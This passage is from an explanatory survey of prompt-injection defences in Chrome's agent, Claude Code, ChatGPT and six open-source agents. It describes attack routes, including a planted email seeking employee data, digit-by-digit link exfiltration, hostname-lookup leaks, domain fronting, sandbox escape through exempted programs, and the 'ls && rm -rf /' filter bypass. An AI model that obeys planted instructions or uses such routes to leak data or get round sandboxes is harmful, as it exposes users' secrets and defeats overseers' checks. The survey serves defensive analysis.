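Parker writes that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, but the arrangement is nearly the reverse. In those designs, the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text, whereas Chrome's planner does, and Google keeps only the critic away from it. Parker says the web can't poison the critic "directly", but an attacker could still influence it indirectly. A manipulated planner still decides which actions the critic receives, and details of an action, such as the words to type into a form,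 could come from the attacker.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use, because an agent that works across several sites can carry data between them despite the same-origin policy. In Google's design, each task has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The browser can withhold content from all other sites, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. A variant of the critic, which has no access to untrusted web content, decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. The first version tracked only the second list.

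Some of Chrome's checks are deterministic. The browser accepts a web address written by the model only if it is a known public address, because an invented one could contain private data. The agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", since Chrome first has to recognise that an action is consequential. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says any high-stakes action requires explicit human approval, but doesn't explain how Chrome identifies one.

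Suppose the user asks this agent to find the paper supplier's invoice in a webmail account and pay it on the bank's website. The agent may use both sites because both are relevant to the task. A limit on sites can't separate the attacker's email from the genuine invoice, since both are on the same webmail site. The critic would classify a payment of 480 euros as serving the user's goal. The last safeguard is the user, who has to confirm the visit to the bank and probably the payment, but doesn't know the supplier's account number.

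Google hasn't published attack success rates in either account. Parker describes automated tests that use malicious websites to try to derail the agent, and engineers use the results to judge changes. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking these boundaries. Both practices are sensible, but readers can't use them to compare the agent with others.

### Claude Code: rules for commands and a sandbox around them

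Claude Code's permission rules determine whether a shell command may start, by comparing its text with patterns that the user or an administrator has written. Its sandbox restricts what the command can do while it runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces these restrictions on the command and every program it starts, so they hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The name-lookup leak used such a command, `ping`, which the rules let run without approval.

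By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can't contact a new website until the user approves it, or a reviewing model does in auto mode. Anthropic considers both restrictions necessary. A manipulated agent could send out secret keys if it had unrestricted network access, and it could escape the sandbox and regain network access if it had unrestricted file access.

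According to the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local servers that connect the agent to other software. The file-reading tool can therefore open a file that the sandbox blocks, unless a permission rule also forbids it. Running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine puts the shell commands, tools and servers behind one boundary.

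By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if software the sandbox needs is missing. This conflicts with fail-safe defaults, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, under which a system should deny access unless something explicitly permits it. Companies that require the sandbox can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to retry it outside. What happens next depends on the permission mode. Manual mode prompts the user, auto mode has a model review the command, and the mode that bypasses permissions runs it without approval. An allow rule also approves the retry. A user who allowed `curl *`, a pattern that covers a common program for web requests, may have wanted fewer prompts, but the rule also lets those commands run outside the sandbox if they fail inside it. A strict setting turns retries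 off.

Users can exempt particular programs from the sandbox, which creates a problem much like the one with Hardy's compiler. For example, Docker Compose starts other software according to a configuration file. If the user exempts it, the agent can edit that file and then run Docker Compose with the user's full access.

The sandbox also has limits when every command stays inside it. According to the June 2026 documentation, sandboxed commands could by default read almost the entire computer, including the folders where developers usually keep login keys. The network filter relied on the server name that a program supplied and didn't inspect encrypted traffic. Approving a large site such as GitHub could therefore let an attacker receive stolen data through it, and a technique called domain fronting might disguise a connection to an unapproved server. The sandbox did block changes to Claude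 Code's own settings files, the kind of change that made the attack on Amp work.

Permission rules are exact, but they are only as narrow as users make them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It puts rules that allow every command at 5%, and rules that allow a general interpreter such as Python at another 43%. Allowing an interpreter is hardly stricter than allowing every command, because an interpreter can run any program the agent writes.

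Auto mode sets such broad rules aside so that commands can't skip its reviewing model. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, based on the tests described earlier. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode was still optional then, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

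### ChatGPT: restricting what can leave

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. A planted email looked like an ordinary follow-up about a company reorganisation. It said that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and should submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

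OpenAI therefore concentrates on combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous under that influence. The simplest sink is loading a web address, which the attack on ChatGPT's macOS app used to send out the user's conversations.

ChatGPT's agent may load a link automatically only if a separate web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise the agent looks for another source or the user gets a warning. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a list of trusted sites would offer only partial protection, because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, and that frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

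The check is deterministic and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It covers only data in the address, so the page can still contain false claims or planted instructions. An attacker might also bypass the check by publishing ten pages, one for each digit, and waiting for the crawler to find them. If the agent then loaded the pages in the order of a secret number's digits, every address would pass the check, and the attacker could read the number from their server's log.

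Lockdown Mode goes further by removing some of ChatGPT's abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February for organisations whose staff face a high risk of attack, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads. These restrictions remove one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send information out.

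According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the mode doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model or distorting its answers. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. It would probably stop the invoice attack by preventing the payment altogether, since it turns off agent mode and blocks many actions in connected apps.

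Willison welcomed a ChatGPT mode whose protection can't be bypassed by manipulating a language model, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on features that remain available despite unresolved risks, such as network access in Codex, and lets users decide whether to use them.

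On 20 February 2026, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode, OpenAI patched another flaw that let data leak from ChatGPT, this one found by Check Point Research. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reports that planted prompts could make ChatGPT silently send out conversation data through hostname lookups, the same kind of channel that had leaked keys from Claude Code. Checking web addresses doesn't help if data can leave before the program opens a web page.

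Ordinary flaws in the software around the model are also a security risk. The Hacker News (2026) reported a critical command-injection vulnerability in Codex that exposed GitHub access tokens. Command injection is like SQL injection but targets the shell, and unlike prompt injection, it has well-understood remedies.

### Six open-source agents, and no labels

Kim and colleagues compared the defences in six open-source agents, three for programming (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three for operating websites (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern). Many of the defences were only partial, and none of the agents tracked information flow. The developers were still updating all six, so the comparison describes the agents only as they were at the time.

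The programming agents mainly restricted actions. Codex ran shell commands in a sandbox by default, with no network access, and required the user's approval to run one outside it. Gemini CLI relied mostly on approval prompts and left container setup to users. OpenHands had the model rate the risk of each of its tool calls and required consent for the high-risk ones. This is weak against prompt injection, because text that causes the model to make a harmful call may also cause it to rate the call as safe.

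The web agents put more effort into filtering pages and protecting credentials. Browser Use replaced passwords with placeholders before the text reached an outside model provider, and the user specified which site could receive each real password. The placeholders are a useful form of least privilege because a model that never receives a password can't be tricked into repeating it. But none of the three agents asked the user to approve consequential actions such as purchases.

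Kim and colleagues also studied five reported vulnerabilities in AutoGPT, an early and popular agent. One defence against harmful commands checked only the first word of each line against a list of permitted programs. The line `ls && rm -rf /` passed because it begins with `ls`, which harmlessly lists files, even though the second half deletes everything the program can reach. Gemini CLI avoided this mistake by splitting a line into separate commands and storing a decision for each.

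AutoGPT's patches limited what an attack could achieve but didn't stop planted text from steering the agent. Kim and colleagues consider this a gap and recommend scanning the input as well. Such scanners have done badly against adaptive attackers, so limiting the damage first seems reasonable. The incomplete patches are a more serious problem, because the check on a command's first word was supposed to work even if the model had been fooled.

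OpenHands and Nanobrowser had some privilege separation. OpenHands divided tools among agents, so one could edit files and another could browse the web. Nanobrowser separated a planner from a navigator that operated the pages, so an attacker who fooled the navigator couldn't directly change the plan. This separation was less strict than the dual-model pattern because the navigator both read untrusted pages and acted on them.

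In these accounts of their products, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe a complete split of that kind or labels that follow individual values either. Chrome's lists of sites come closest to labels, but they apply to whole websites and don't record which email an account number came from. ChatGPT's link check controls one way data can leave, but it doesn't track what the model has read. The likely reason is that strict designs make systems less useful, an effect researchers have measured.

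### Where the guidance agrees, and who writes the policy

Official and industry guidance generally advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to limit the damage, as David C does in a post for the National Cyber Security Centre. In a 2025 paper on agent security, Google recommends that agents have well-defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. The first three risks on OWASP's list for agentic applications are hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges.

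OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls they would place on a human employee in the same position. A customer-service worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a dishonest customer, so a company caps refunds in software instead of relying on the worker's judgement. Similarly, the mail assistant could have the controls that a finance department applies to a junior bookkeeper, such as a payment limit and a separate procedure for new payees.

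The companies differ on who should give the second approval. Google wants a person to approve high-stakes actions, and OpenAI asks the user about links that could leak data. Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with checks by a model after people approved many dangerous commands in its tests. These positions are largely compatible, since Anthropic's evidence concerns frequent prompts during programming and Google's rule covers rare events such as payments.

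Defence in depth, which means using several different protections in case one fails, is the most common recommendation. Kim and colleagues also warn that one layer can weaken another, which the product announcements don't mention. For example, a filter that cleans incoming text might also remove safety instructions that a later check relies on. Developers therefore need to test the layers together.

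All of this guidance leaves users and developers to set the policy themselves. Anthropic makes users responsible for approving only trusted domains and warns that anything the agent can read can leak through any network access they permit. In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new ability needs configuring, and gives this as a reason for having a model review actions instead. Meta's Rule of Two likewise leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive.

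Those decisions can be difficult for workplace administrators. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in a managed workspace, so an administrator has to choose which apps, and which actions within them, to allow. OpenAI's advice to administrators treats an action as risky if it changes something, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator is confident that an attacker can't observe the result. To apply this to a shared calendar, the administrator would have to know who can see each calendar, including guests from other companies.

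Businesses can apply their existing staff permissions to agents. Berschadski explains that an agent in the business version of Chrome can't access or export data that its user isn't authorised to access or export. This prevents the narrower kind of confused deputy, in which an agent has permissions that its user lacks. But an employee's permissions cover a whole job, and under least privilege an agent should have only the permissions it needs for one task. A bookkeeper who may pay any supplier would pass that full authority on to the agent.

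Chrome's model-written list of sites is the main attempt among these products to fit permissions to each task without asking anyone to write them. It saves the user work, but a model decides which sites are relevant, and a list of sites is still too coarse for the invoice example. To pay a new supplier safely, the company would need its own rule for how someone confirms the account number.
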